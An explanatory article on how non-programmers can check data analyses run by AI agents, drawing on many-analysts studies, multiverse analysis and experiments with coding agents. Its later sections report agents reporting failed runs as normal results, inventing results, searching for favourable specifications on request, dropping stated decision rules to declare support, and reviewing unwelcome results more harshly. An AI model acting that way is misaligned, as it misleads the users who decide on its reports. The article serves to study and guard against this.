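# How non-programmers can check data analyses that AI agents run for them

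## What can go wrong between the question and the answer?

An AI agent for data analysis is a system built on a large language model. It writes code, runs it, looks at the output and writes more code until it has a result to report. The user supplies a data file and a question in ordinary language. The agent then cleans the data, picks a statistical method, applies it and writes up a conclusion.

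Both experts and non-experts now use AI to analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. Most of them could probably read the code if they had to, but many business users could not. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 26 marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science, and 18 of them used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data at least once a week. Users like these know their subject and may spot an absurd result at a glance, but they cannot check the code line by line.

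An analysis can go wrong without producing an error message. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero on test tasks. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. This percentage covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, but it does mean that a user who waits for an error message will miss most failures.

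### From request to report

In an invented example, a school draws lots to decide which 100 of 200 pupils get extra tutoring. A year later, the head teacher has a spreadsheet with one row per pupil, showing the pupil's gain (the change in test score over the year), and asks an agent whether the tutoring worked.

The request itself leaves open whether to judge the programme on every pupil who got a place or only on those who kept coming, and how large a gain counts as working. Gunsilius and colleagues note that some researchers specify a whole design for the agent, while others might ask it to "find me something interesting".

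The next step, data cleaning, can also go wrong. Two untutored pupils missed the final test, and the school office typed −99 in the gain column for them. Any teacher can see that this is not a score, but a computer program will treat it as one unless the agent's code excludes it. Such codes are common in real files. UK Biobank, a large British health database, mostly uses −1 and −3 for answers such as "Prefer not to answer", and *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk, had to recode 3,994,257 of these non-answers across 1,336 variables. Deleting every negative number would have removed real answers too, because −10 in the same database can mean "Less than a year".

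In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to reproduce published results on immigration and social policy. One of the surveys recorded "no answer" on income as 999,996. The original paper did not explain how it treated that code or made three other choices about the sample, so different runs handled them differently. This changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000.

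Next the agent constructs the variables it will compare. For the school, it has to decide who counts as tutored, because 20 of the 100 pupils left the tutoring partway through but still took the final test. Then it picks a statistical model, the formula that turns the columns into a result. The simplest model here subtracts the untutored pupils' average gain from the tutored pupils' average gain. The result is the estimate, a best guess at the size of the effect. Each decision the agent could have made differently is an analytic choice, and one complete set of choices, from raw file to estimate, is a specification.

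The agent needs a decision rule to turn its estimates into a verdict on "did it work?". Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of counting a hypothesis as supported if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. The agent then writes a report containing the verdict, some numbers and an account of the method. Verdicts can fail to match the estimates when people do the analysis, too. Among the 73 human research teams that Alizadeh and colleagues used as a baseline, the share of test results favouring the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

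### Three answers from one spreadsheet

In this invented example, the 80 pupils who finished the tutoring gained 6 points on average, the 20 who left lost 4, and the 98 untutored pupils with valid scores gained 3.

| What the agent does | Tutored average | Untutored average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone with a valid score | (80 × 6 − 20 × 4) / 100 = 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Drops the 20 leavers | 6 | 3 | +3 |
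| Keeps everyone, but reads the two −99s as real gains | 4 | (98 × 3 − 2 × 99) / 100 = 0.96 | +3.04 |

A head teacher who reads that tutoring added about 3 points cannot tell from the figure whether the agent threw out a fifth of the tutored pupils or mistook the code for a missed test for two catastrophic scores. Nor does the figure look odd. Three points is roughly what someone who had paid for tutoring might hope to see. (An agent that did both things at once would arrive at 6 − 0.96 = +5.04, which might at least raise an eyebrow.)

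### What a p-value and a confidence interval cover

Reports usually give a p-value and a confidence interval with an estimate, and both can look like a guarantee of quality. Suppose the standard deviation of gains, the usual measure of their spread, is 7 points within each group (finishers, leavers and untutored pupils). The estimate of +3 then has a p-value of about 0.005 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.1.

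Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is usually that the effect is zero, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean there is a 0.5% chance that the tutoring had no effect. The other assumptions are broader than most users would guess, and include that nobody chose this analysis because of its result.

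A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well if the assumptions hold. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. The interval accounts only for chance. Dropping the leavers does not widen it noticeably, but the two −99s do because they inflate the spread. The estimate of +3.04 then has an interval from −0.5 to 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.09, so under the common 0.05 threshold the agent would report no clear effect. But small groups and very mixed pupils also produce wide intervals, so that result would not show that two spreadsheet cells were the cause.

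Trained people also misread these numbers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found misreadings in every group. Showing an effect with its confidence interval instead of a p-value reduced some mistakes, but error rates stayed high.

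Agents add another difficulty because they normally look at the data before they settle on an analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that studies a minimum-wage rise, looks at both teenagers and adults, and reports on teenagers because the effect on them looks larger. Even if the code is flawless, the description is accurate, and there is no intent to deceive, the p-value is misleading because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to test it.

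### The quantity the user wanted

An analysis can produce a valid p-value but answer the wrong question. The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to measure. In *What is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart ask authors to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". This suits non-programmers because it requires knowledge of the subject but no code.

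The school could be asking about at least two effects. One is the average effect of giving pupils a place in tutoring, whether or not they stay. The other is the effect on the kind of pupil who would finish. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, includes both among its five standard ways of handling people who stop. The Education Endowment Foundation's *evaluation glossary* explains that people who drop out are likely to differ from those who stay, for instance in motivation, so leaving them out calls for caution. The usual remedy is to keep them in the analysis, an approach called "intention to treat".

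The +1 in the example estimates the effect of giving pupils a place. The +3 does not cleanly estimate the effect on finishers, because the agent compared only the more persistent tutored pupils with the whole untutored group. That group includes pupils who would have left if they had drawn a place, and nobody can identify them.

Human researchers are often vague about what their results represent. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of medical trials published in 2020 in which 98% of the reports did not try to describe what their effect represented. In 54% of the trials, readers could not work it out from the methods either. One trial of a skin drug included every participant in its analysis, but the effect it reported was for a hypothetical situation in which everyone stayed on the treatment and nobody was allowed rescue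 medication. A user who checked only that the analysis included every participant would have missed this.

### Five kinds of failure

A coding error is code that does something other than what the analysis calls for. Averaging in the −99s is one example. Yan and colleagues describe another, in which an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Instead of matching rows by rank, it paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* mentions a landmark social science study that was retracted over a coding error, after its lead investigator had received millions of dollars in funding based largely on the findings.

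An indefensible choice is one that no competent analyst would accept for the question at hand, even if the code carries it out correctly. A programmer could therefore read every line and find no bug. For example, if the head teacher wants to know whether to offer tutoring to the whole school, dropping the pupils who gave up on it would be indefensible.

Other choices are defensible but still decide the result. Some analysts would compare raw gains, others would adjust for where each pupil started, and either could give good reasons. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) starts from the premise that different justifiable analyses can address the same question with the same data. In such a case there is no mistake to correct, but the user needs to know that the answer depends on the choice. Whether a choice is defensible also depends on the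 question. If the head teacher had asked only about pupils who stay to the end, some analysts would accept leaving out those who left early, with a warning about the comparison group.

An undisclosed change is a departure from the request or the plan that the report does not mention. For example, the head teacher asks for all pupils to be included, but the agent drops 20 without saying so. The change might be an improvement, but the user has no chance to judge it. People often do this too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 medical trials with their original protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or omitted a main outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, the figure was 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

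Finally, the report may misstate the work. The agent finds an effect of +1 with an interval from −1.1 to 3.1 and writes that tutoring clearly helps, or it drops the leavers and writes that it analysed all 100 tutored pupils. Human researchers make such errors too. *Correction notices in psychology* quotes one notice whose authors blamed values copied from old drafts, overlooked lines in the software's output and references to outdated datasets. The calculation itself can be correct, so a user who had it repeated would get the right number and would find the fault only by comparing that number with the report's wording.

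### Reproducible, robust and correct

These failures call for different checks, which people often confuse. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes reproducibility, which concerns repeating the same analysis on the same data to answer the same question, from robustness, which concerns answering that question with other justifiable analyses of the same data. A multiverse analysis involves running all the defensible specifications and looking at the spread of results. Rasmussen, Whitley and Welty (2023), in *Pragmatic reproducible research*, use "computational reproducibility" for getting the same results again from the same data, code and documentation.

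Reproducibility and robustness don't guarantee that a result is correct. Simply Statistics' *The Real Reason Reproducible Research is Important* (2014) warned that a study can be reproducible and still be wrong. In the spreadsheet example, anyone who reruns the faulty code gets +3.04 every time. The result could also seem robust, because the estimate will probably stay near +3 when the analysis adjusts for age or starting score, as long as every version uses the same uncleaned column.

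A failure to reproduce a claim does not settle much either. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent rework 20 published cancer studies. They traced 251 of its 420 failures to data problems, mostly data that were no longer available, and 48 to the agent's own errors, such as selecting the wrong patients.

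### What the user has to work with

When the analysis ends, the user may have the data, the code, the execution log (the record of the commands the agent ran and their output) and the report.

A non-programmer can open the data in a spreadsheet, and someone who knows the school can count the pupils and notice a code such as −99. Recognizing less obvious codes, like UK Biobank's −10, also requires the file's documentation. A non-programmer can't read the analysis code, but it is worth keeping because someone else can read it or run it again.

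The report is the only item written for the user, and it only describes the work. Virk and Liu showed participants plain-language explanations and hid the code. They had to exclude errors that exist only in code, such as a call to a nonexistent function, because no one could find them by reading a description. Participants also often missed serious flaws that were visible in the explanations.

Non-programmers can use part of the execution log. Its commands are code, but its output often includes plain numbers, such as how many rows went into a calculation. A line showing 80 tutored pupils instead of 100 would show that the leavers were missing, but finding that line is harder than understanding it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people reading a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors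 with large consequences. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

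## How far do results depend on choices that are all defensible?

Researchers test how far defensible choices can change an answer by running many-analysts studies, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data.

### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to send a player off with a red card if he has dark skin than if he has light skin. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met over their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs.

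The project converted the teams' answers to a common scale, the odds ratio. Here it compares the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin, so 1 means no difference. The median answer was 1.31, or 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players, and the answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for darker-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

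The 20–9 split makes the teams sound further apart than they were, because 27 of the 29 estimated higher odds. The verdicts also depended on the width of each team's confidence interval, not just the size of its estimate. One team estimated 3% higher odds and counted as a "yes" because its interval was very narrow. Another estimated 28% higher odds and counted as a "no" because its interval was wide. The largest estimate, an odds ratio of 2.93, was also a "no" because its interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. A user who heard only the verdicts would have had little idea that most estimates pointed the same way or that some were very uncertain.

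The 29 teams differed in their statistical models and adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Adjusting means trying to compare like with like, for example defenders with defenders. About two-thirds of the teams adjusted for the player's position, and three adjusted only for the number of games.

After the results came in, one team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain some of the "no" answers. The data listed each player's club at the time of collection, but players had received many of their red cards earlier in their careers, when they might have played for other clubs. The analysts could not agree on whether the adjustment was defensible. The coordinators asked the ten teams that had used it to rerun their models without it, then let each team decide which version to keep.

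### Immigration and finance

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2022) ran a similar experiment with 73 teams on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Alizadeh and colleagues later used these teams as a human baseline for their agents. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) count 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most were near zero, perhaps partly because the teams' first task was to reproduce a published analysis that had found no effect.

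In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same data and hypotheses, and called the variation in the teams' results "nonstandard errors". The name plays on the standard error, which measures sampling chance and which analysts use to calculate confidence intervals. Variation between analysts comes on top of sampling chance. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that earlier many-analysts studies suggest this variation can move estimates more than sampling chance would.

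### One hundred published claims

Projects like these might exaggerate the problem if their organisers picked topics on which they expected analysts to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* therefore used a random sample, balanced across fields, of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts received the same claim and the original data. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

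| What the project counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Claims on which every reanalyst agreed with the original | 34% |
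| Claims on which more than half of the reanalysts agreed with it | 80% |

The effect sizes are in Cohen's d, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. In the tutoring example, where the standard deviation within groups was 7 points, 0.05 is about a third of a point and 0.20 is 1.4 points. The narrower band is very strict, but even with the wider one, more than four in ten reanalyses gave a noticeably different effect size.

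The new estimates also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favored large effects, the reanalysts may have favored small ones, or both.

All reanalysts agreed with the original study on nearly half of the experimental claims, but on fewer than a third of the claims from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. Analysts usually have fewer decisions to make with experiments. The head teacher, who drew lots, can therefore be somewhat more confident in the result than a sales manager who wants to know from old records whether a discount worked.

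These percentages are not the odds that someone else would confirm a user's own result. The project dropped studies whose numbers it had tried and failed to reproduce. The reanalysts could also read the original paper, which probably nudged some of them towards its method. But researchers like to find something new, which may have pushed some away from that method.

### Running the alternatives

A multiverse analysis lets a single analyst work through the alternatives, so a head teacher with one spreadsheet doesn't need to recruit 29 teams. Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* how that team took a published study of women's fertility, relationship status and political attitudes and asked which other analysis choices would have been plausible. The team arrived at between 120 and 210 specifications.

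The analyst first lists the choices. For the tutoring data, these might include how to read the −99s, whether to keep the pupils who left the tutoring, whether to adjust for starting scores, whether to limit the influence of extreme gains, and what to do about the two pupils who missed the final test.

The next step is to strike out the invalid options, here reading −99 as a real gain and, for a decision about the whole school, dropping the leavers. Three choices remain, each with two options:

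- Compare raw gains, or adjust for starting scores.
- Leave extreme gains alone, or cap them so that a few pupils cannot dominate the average.
- Leave out the two pupils who missed the test, or use their mock-exam results, which showed no gain.

Three choices with two options each can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, called specifications. The analyst runs all eight and sorts the estimates.

| Starting scores | Extreme gains | Missed tests | Effect |
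|---|---|---|---|
| Not adjusted | Left alone | Pupils left out | +1.0 |
| Not adjusted | Left alone | Mock exam used | +1.1 |
| Not adjusted | Capped | Pupils left out | +1.3 |
| Not adjusted | Capped | Mock exam used | +1.4 |
| Adjusted | Left alone | Pupils left out | +2.3 |
| Adjusted | Left alone | Mock exam used | +2.4 |
| Adjusted | Capped | Pupils left out | +2.6 |
| Adjusted | Capped | Mock exam used | +2.7 |

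Finally, the analyst looks for the choice that changes the estimate most. Using the mock exam adds 0.1 and capping adds 0.3, but adjusting for starting scores adds 1.3. In this example, the tutored pupils happened to start with higher scores, and pupils who start high tend to gain less, so comparing raw gains makes the tutoring look less effective.

Suppose the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in the four adjusted specifications and includes it in the four unadjusted ones. An agent that ran only one of the eight could honestly report either a clear effect or no clear effect, depending on whether it adjusted. The head teacher can understand that choice without reading code.

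A table is no use for showing thousands of specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) proposed the specification curve, a chart that plots the estimates from smallest to largest above a grid showing which options produced each one. For the school, the curve would jump halfway along, and the grid would show that every estimate to the right of the jump was adjusted for starting scores. Large multiverses are easy to create, since 20 two-way choices give more than a million combinations. Rohrer and colleagues mention analyses with billions.

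A specification curve analysis can also produce one p-value for the whole curve. In the school's case, the analyst could shuffle the "tutored" labels among the pupils many times and rerun all eight specifications after each shuffle. The p-value would be the share of shuffles that give a curve at least as favourable as the real one. Rohrer and colleagues note doubts about whether such a p-value tests the hypothesis readers have in mind.

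### Why the specifications are not votes

Half of the school's specifications show a clear effect, but this does not mean there is a 50% chance that tutoring works. Rohrer and colleagues use the name "illusion of probability" for the mistake of reading such a share as a probability. Some specifications may be much better than others, and many are near-copies. If the analyst tried three slightly different caps in the adjusted versions only, eight of the 12 specifications would show a clear effect, without any new information about the pupils.

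The alternative is to treat every result from an acceptable specification as possible, even if only one specification gives it. This avoids counting nearly identical specifications as extra evidence, but it makes the first two steps even more important, because one bad specification can widen the range of results.

People disagree about which choices belong on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The first group concluded that any link was small. The second objected to some of the first group's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. A user who receives a chart of 10,000 specifications should therefore ask who chose them, because the number alone can make the analysis look thorough.

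### What the spread means

Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that even honest experts may find it hard to avoid such variation when the data are complex. Balázs Aczél, who co-led the 100-study project, says in the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings* that the results do not discredit earlier research, but that a single analysis often understates the uncertainty.

The football project supports this view, since neither expertise nor quality ratings explained the differences there. In the 100-study project, self-rated statistical expertise also made no visible difference. Conclusions from analyses that other experts rated as high quality held up somewhat less often in that project than conclusions from analyses rated as medium quality, though this could be noise.

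These ratings cannot rule out mistakes, however. In the football project's first review round, the raters read summaries of each method, and the reviewers in the immigration experiment saw only a verbal description of each model, so both groups would have missed a coding error. The 100-study team accepts that weak work by the reanalysts or the original authors may explain some of the disagreement.

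Results also vary because analysts answer different questions. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to get red cards?" could be about the overall difference between two groups of players, or about how referees treat two players who are alike in everything but skin tone. An analyst should not adjust for position when answering the first question, but probably should for the second, because defenders may commit more fouls than strikers. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the football results varied much less among analyses that plausibly estimate the same quantity.

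This explanation is probably the most useful one for a non-programmer, who can specify the estimand in plain words before the agent starts. Doing so does not solve the whole problem, though. When a critic wanted to restrict Ganslmeier and Vlandas's multiverse to "justified" models, they pointed out in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that researchers heavily contest what counts as justified. In the 100-study project, the organisers chose claims that each matched a single test in the original paper, and the analysts had access to that paper. About a quarter of the reanalyses still failed to reach the original conclusion. The claims were in conceptual rather than statistical language, so some of that disagreement may still have come from analysts interpreting the question differently.

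### Do researchers' views steer their choices?

Analysts may also drift towards specifications that give the answer they want. Before the immigration teams analysed anything, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as in between.

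Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams produced more positive estimates of immigration's effect on support for social programmes than anti-immigration teams did, even after adjusting for team size and the researchers' disciplines and experience. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Combinations of five design choices accounted for 54% to 68% of the gap, depending on how a team's views were measured. One of the five was whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year.

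Reviewers who did not know which team had produced each model gave lower average scores to models from pro- and anti-immigration teams than to models from moderate teams. Borjas and Breznau could not tell whether any team had chosen a model because of its result, and they acknowledge that nine anti-immigration teams is a small number.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted that conclusion, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant when those estimates are restored.

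A blog post about the comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains why these four teams could not affect the estimate. Borjas and Breznau compared teams within categories of academic discipline, and each of the four was alone in its category, with no other team to compare it to. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment called for a correction.

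Borjas and Breznau tried 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl, on the other side of the dispute, tried 84 and, according to the blog post, found a significant effect in only three: the original authors' preferred model and two similar models.

The raw averages of the two camps differed little, and the gap became large only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend the adjustment by arguing that a researcher's training may shape both political views and methods. Their critics respond that Borjas and Breznau never explain why discipline would have hidden the effect. For now, it seems safer to treat the influence of researchers' politics as possible but not established. Whether or not politics played a part, two teams of professionals using the same file could not agree on whether one of them had made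 a coding error or a legitimate choice.

### One correct analysis among several

An analysis can therefore be correct and still produce a result that is not typical of what other competent analysts would find. Reading or rerunning the code would not reveal this, because the code contains only the choices the analyst made.

Outright reversals seem rare, at least for published claims. A user is more likely to hear "clear effect" when another analyst would have said "no clear effect", or vice versa. The size of an effect is less dependable than its direction, which matters when a decision depends on the size, for instance if tutoring is worth its price at 3 points but not at 1.

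AI agents may vary less than people do, or in different ways. An agent that runs a multiverse may also draw up the list of choices. In a useful report, the head teacher would read that tutoring added between 1.0 and 2.7 points across the eight specifications, and that most of the difference came from whether the analysis adjusted for starting scores.

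## Do AI agents vary as human analysts do, and can a request steer them?

Measuring how much human analysts disagree took dozens of research teams and a great deal of coordination. Repeating the experiment with AI agents takes much less work. A researcher gives an agent the data and the question, then starts again with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier runs. The researcher can also change a sentence in the request and see how the answers change, which would be hard to do with 73 human teams.

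### Agents vary too, but along different lines

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question from the human project to Claude Code (with Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (with OpenAI's GPT-5.5), 20 times each. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most confidence intervals included zero, and the agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

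The agents made different choices from the human teams, though. The researchers coded 174 choices in every model, and no agent's model matched a human team's on all of them. Human teams made 32 choices that neither agent made, such as adding Hungary, Latvia or Poland to the countries compared. A typical pair of Codex models shared 70% of their choices, compared with about 45% for a pair of human or Claude Code models. Several Codex runs may therefore agree partly because Codex tends to make the same choices.

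Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment in which agents tested whether football referees send off dark-skinned players more often, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their general ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) in advance, which removes one of the main reasons human analysts disagree.

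The agents still disagreed. On the TV-news question, even runs that passed a quality check gave some positive estimates and some negative ones. The agents differed in how many variables they adjusted for, what type of model they used, how they calculated the uncertainty and whether they combined survey years.

### Five prompts for the same job

Bertran and colleagues used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They gave each agent one of five prompts. A separate AI auditor decided whether each analysis was acceptable.

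| Prompt | What it told the agent | Rejected, all models | Rejected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | Nothing about the expected answer | 23% | 5% |
| Believing | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on this analysis | 22% | 3% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most favourable analysis that is still defensible | 53% | 41% |
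| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same search, as the overriding goal, with no mention of the exercise in the report | 57% | 48% |

With all four models, the agent declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the strongly confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the TV-news question and 66 on the programming question. Most of the gap came from the two prompts that asked for a search. The believing and sceptical prompts, which only gave the agent an expectation, produced modest differences.

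The team had added the auditor after some pilot runs reported invented results and others recited the published football findings instead of analysing the file. It was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to act as a journal reviewer, and it read the whole record of each run, including the code and its output. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. The rejected runs were much more likely to have searched through specifications, overclaimed or estimated the wrong quantity. (Sonnet's own analyses had the lowest rejection rate. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, or it may have been lenient with work that resembled its own.)

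Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between prompts but did not close it. Some steered analyses therefore passed a reviewer that had the complete record, and a user who has only the report has much less information to check.

In a more encouraging part of the experiment, the researchers gave agents the written specification of one of the 29 human teams in the football project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the human team's result, and the decisions that the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. The test used only one specification, and other studies may leave more important gaps. But it suggests that a detailed request narrows the range of answers, even when an agent is free to ignore parts of it.

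### An instruction that changed the verdict but not the numbers

Alizadeh and colleagues also varied the prompt. In one version, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. In another, the confirmatory version, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

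| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Confirmatory instruction | 18 | 5 |

The confirmatory instruction raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could easily be chance. Someone who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the instruction's effect.

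The researchers attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. By default, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support. Under the confirmatory instruction, only eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule found support.

Missing rules cannot fully explain the 18 verdicts of support, however. Even if all 12 runs without a rule ended in support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. In the default runs, none of the 11 with a rule did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan also fell from ten to two, so several agents seem to have written a rule and then left it out of the conclusion. In one run, the plan's main test, which used a combined score, was not significant, and the agent instead chose a looser rule that counted how many separate results pointed in the right direction.

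A user who asks for a decision rule should therefore also check that the conclusion follows the rule, which takes no code. If the plan requires four significant results out of six and the results table shows one, the verdict should be "not supported", regardless of how the agent describes the results in the surrounding text.

Codex hardly changed under the same instruction. Three of its plans stated a rule, compared with none by default, and it more often used rules that either of two results could satisfy, which gives a hypothesis two chances to pass. With only two agents and one research question, it is hard to tell which agent is more typical.

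### Requests that agents refuse

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with two models, four published papers and eight prompts. The agents refused when a prompt openly asked them to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They complied when a prompt presented the same search as a responsible way to report uncertainty, by finding the largest estimate the data could plausibly support.

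An honest user might use wording close to that. A head teacher who asks for "the most that tutoring could have helped" may mean the top of a confidence interval, while the agent may search for the specification that gives the largest estimate. That estimate could still be useful if the report labels it as a best case, but it would be misleading to present it to the governors as the effect of tutoring.

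*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) interprets both this experiment and the one by Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit prompting can push agents to inflate estimates, while ordinary or directional wording produces only modest shifts. That would reassure users who don't intend to cheat, but two other experiments make it harder to accept as a general rule.

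### "Determine" and "show"

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, made only small changes to their prompts. They created data on hospital prices in which mergers raised prices in three of six departments, with an average increase of about 4% across all six by the end of the period. Their neutral request began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". One leading version began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and another asked the model to show that hospitals do not raise them.

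They tried these requests on 14 models and collected 2,160 responses. For half of the responses, the models received a copy of the data with the hospitals relabelled as shops. Among the best-performing models, estimates tended to rise when the user wanted to show a price increase and to shrink towards zero when the user wanted to show none. The shrinkage was especially strong for Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the newest models in the test. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording were often the easiest to steer, so choosing a more capable model did not protect against steering in this test.

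Part of this shift may have come from the models' stated conclusions rather than their calculations. Allen and Peterson counted every "no effect" conclusion as an estimate of zero, so a model that ran the same regression but concluded there was no effect could still lower the average. The user gets a wrong conclusion either way, but the difference matters for checking because a report may contain a correct number and a wrong conclusion.

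People may also steer an agent without meaning to. In an office, "show that" often means "prepare something on", but an agent may take it as an instruction about what result to find.

### A belief and a hundred attempts

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short description of a scientist with strong views, then told it to analyse the data rigorously using its best statistical judgment. They never asked for a particular result. The questions were whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

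In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten models, reviewed all its results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each question, which produced 160 reports.

The reports were consistent with the beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the two camps of agents gave different estimates of how much welfare support would change if the immigrant share rose by one point, with an average gap of 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap among human teams was 0.028, although it is disputed whether researchers' politics influenced those teams. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to break any real link with welfare support.

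According to the agents' records, the two camps had nearly identical results after the first round. The gap widened as they chose what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. In one case, agents from opposite camps started with simple models that gave slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimates as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them. It decided to compare each country with itself over time.

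That second reaction is good statistical practice, and so is checking whether a simple result holds up in several versions. The bias comes from scrutinizing unwelcome results more than welcome ones. A reader couldn't detect it from either agent's final report without also seeing the other 99 models.

### Opposite conclusions that passed review

An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and its pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question. The team also asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields to judge 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three found no major error in 31 of the analyses, or 78%.

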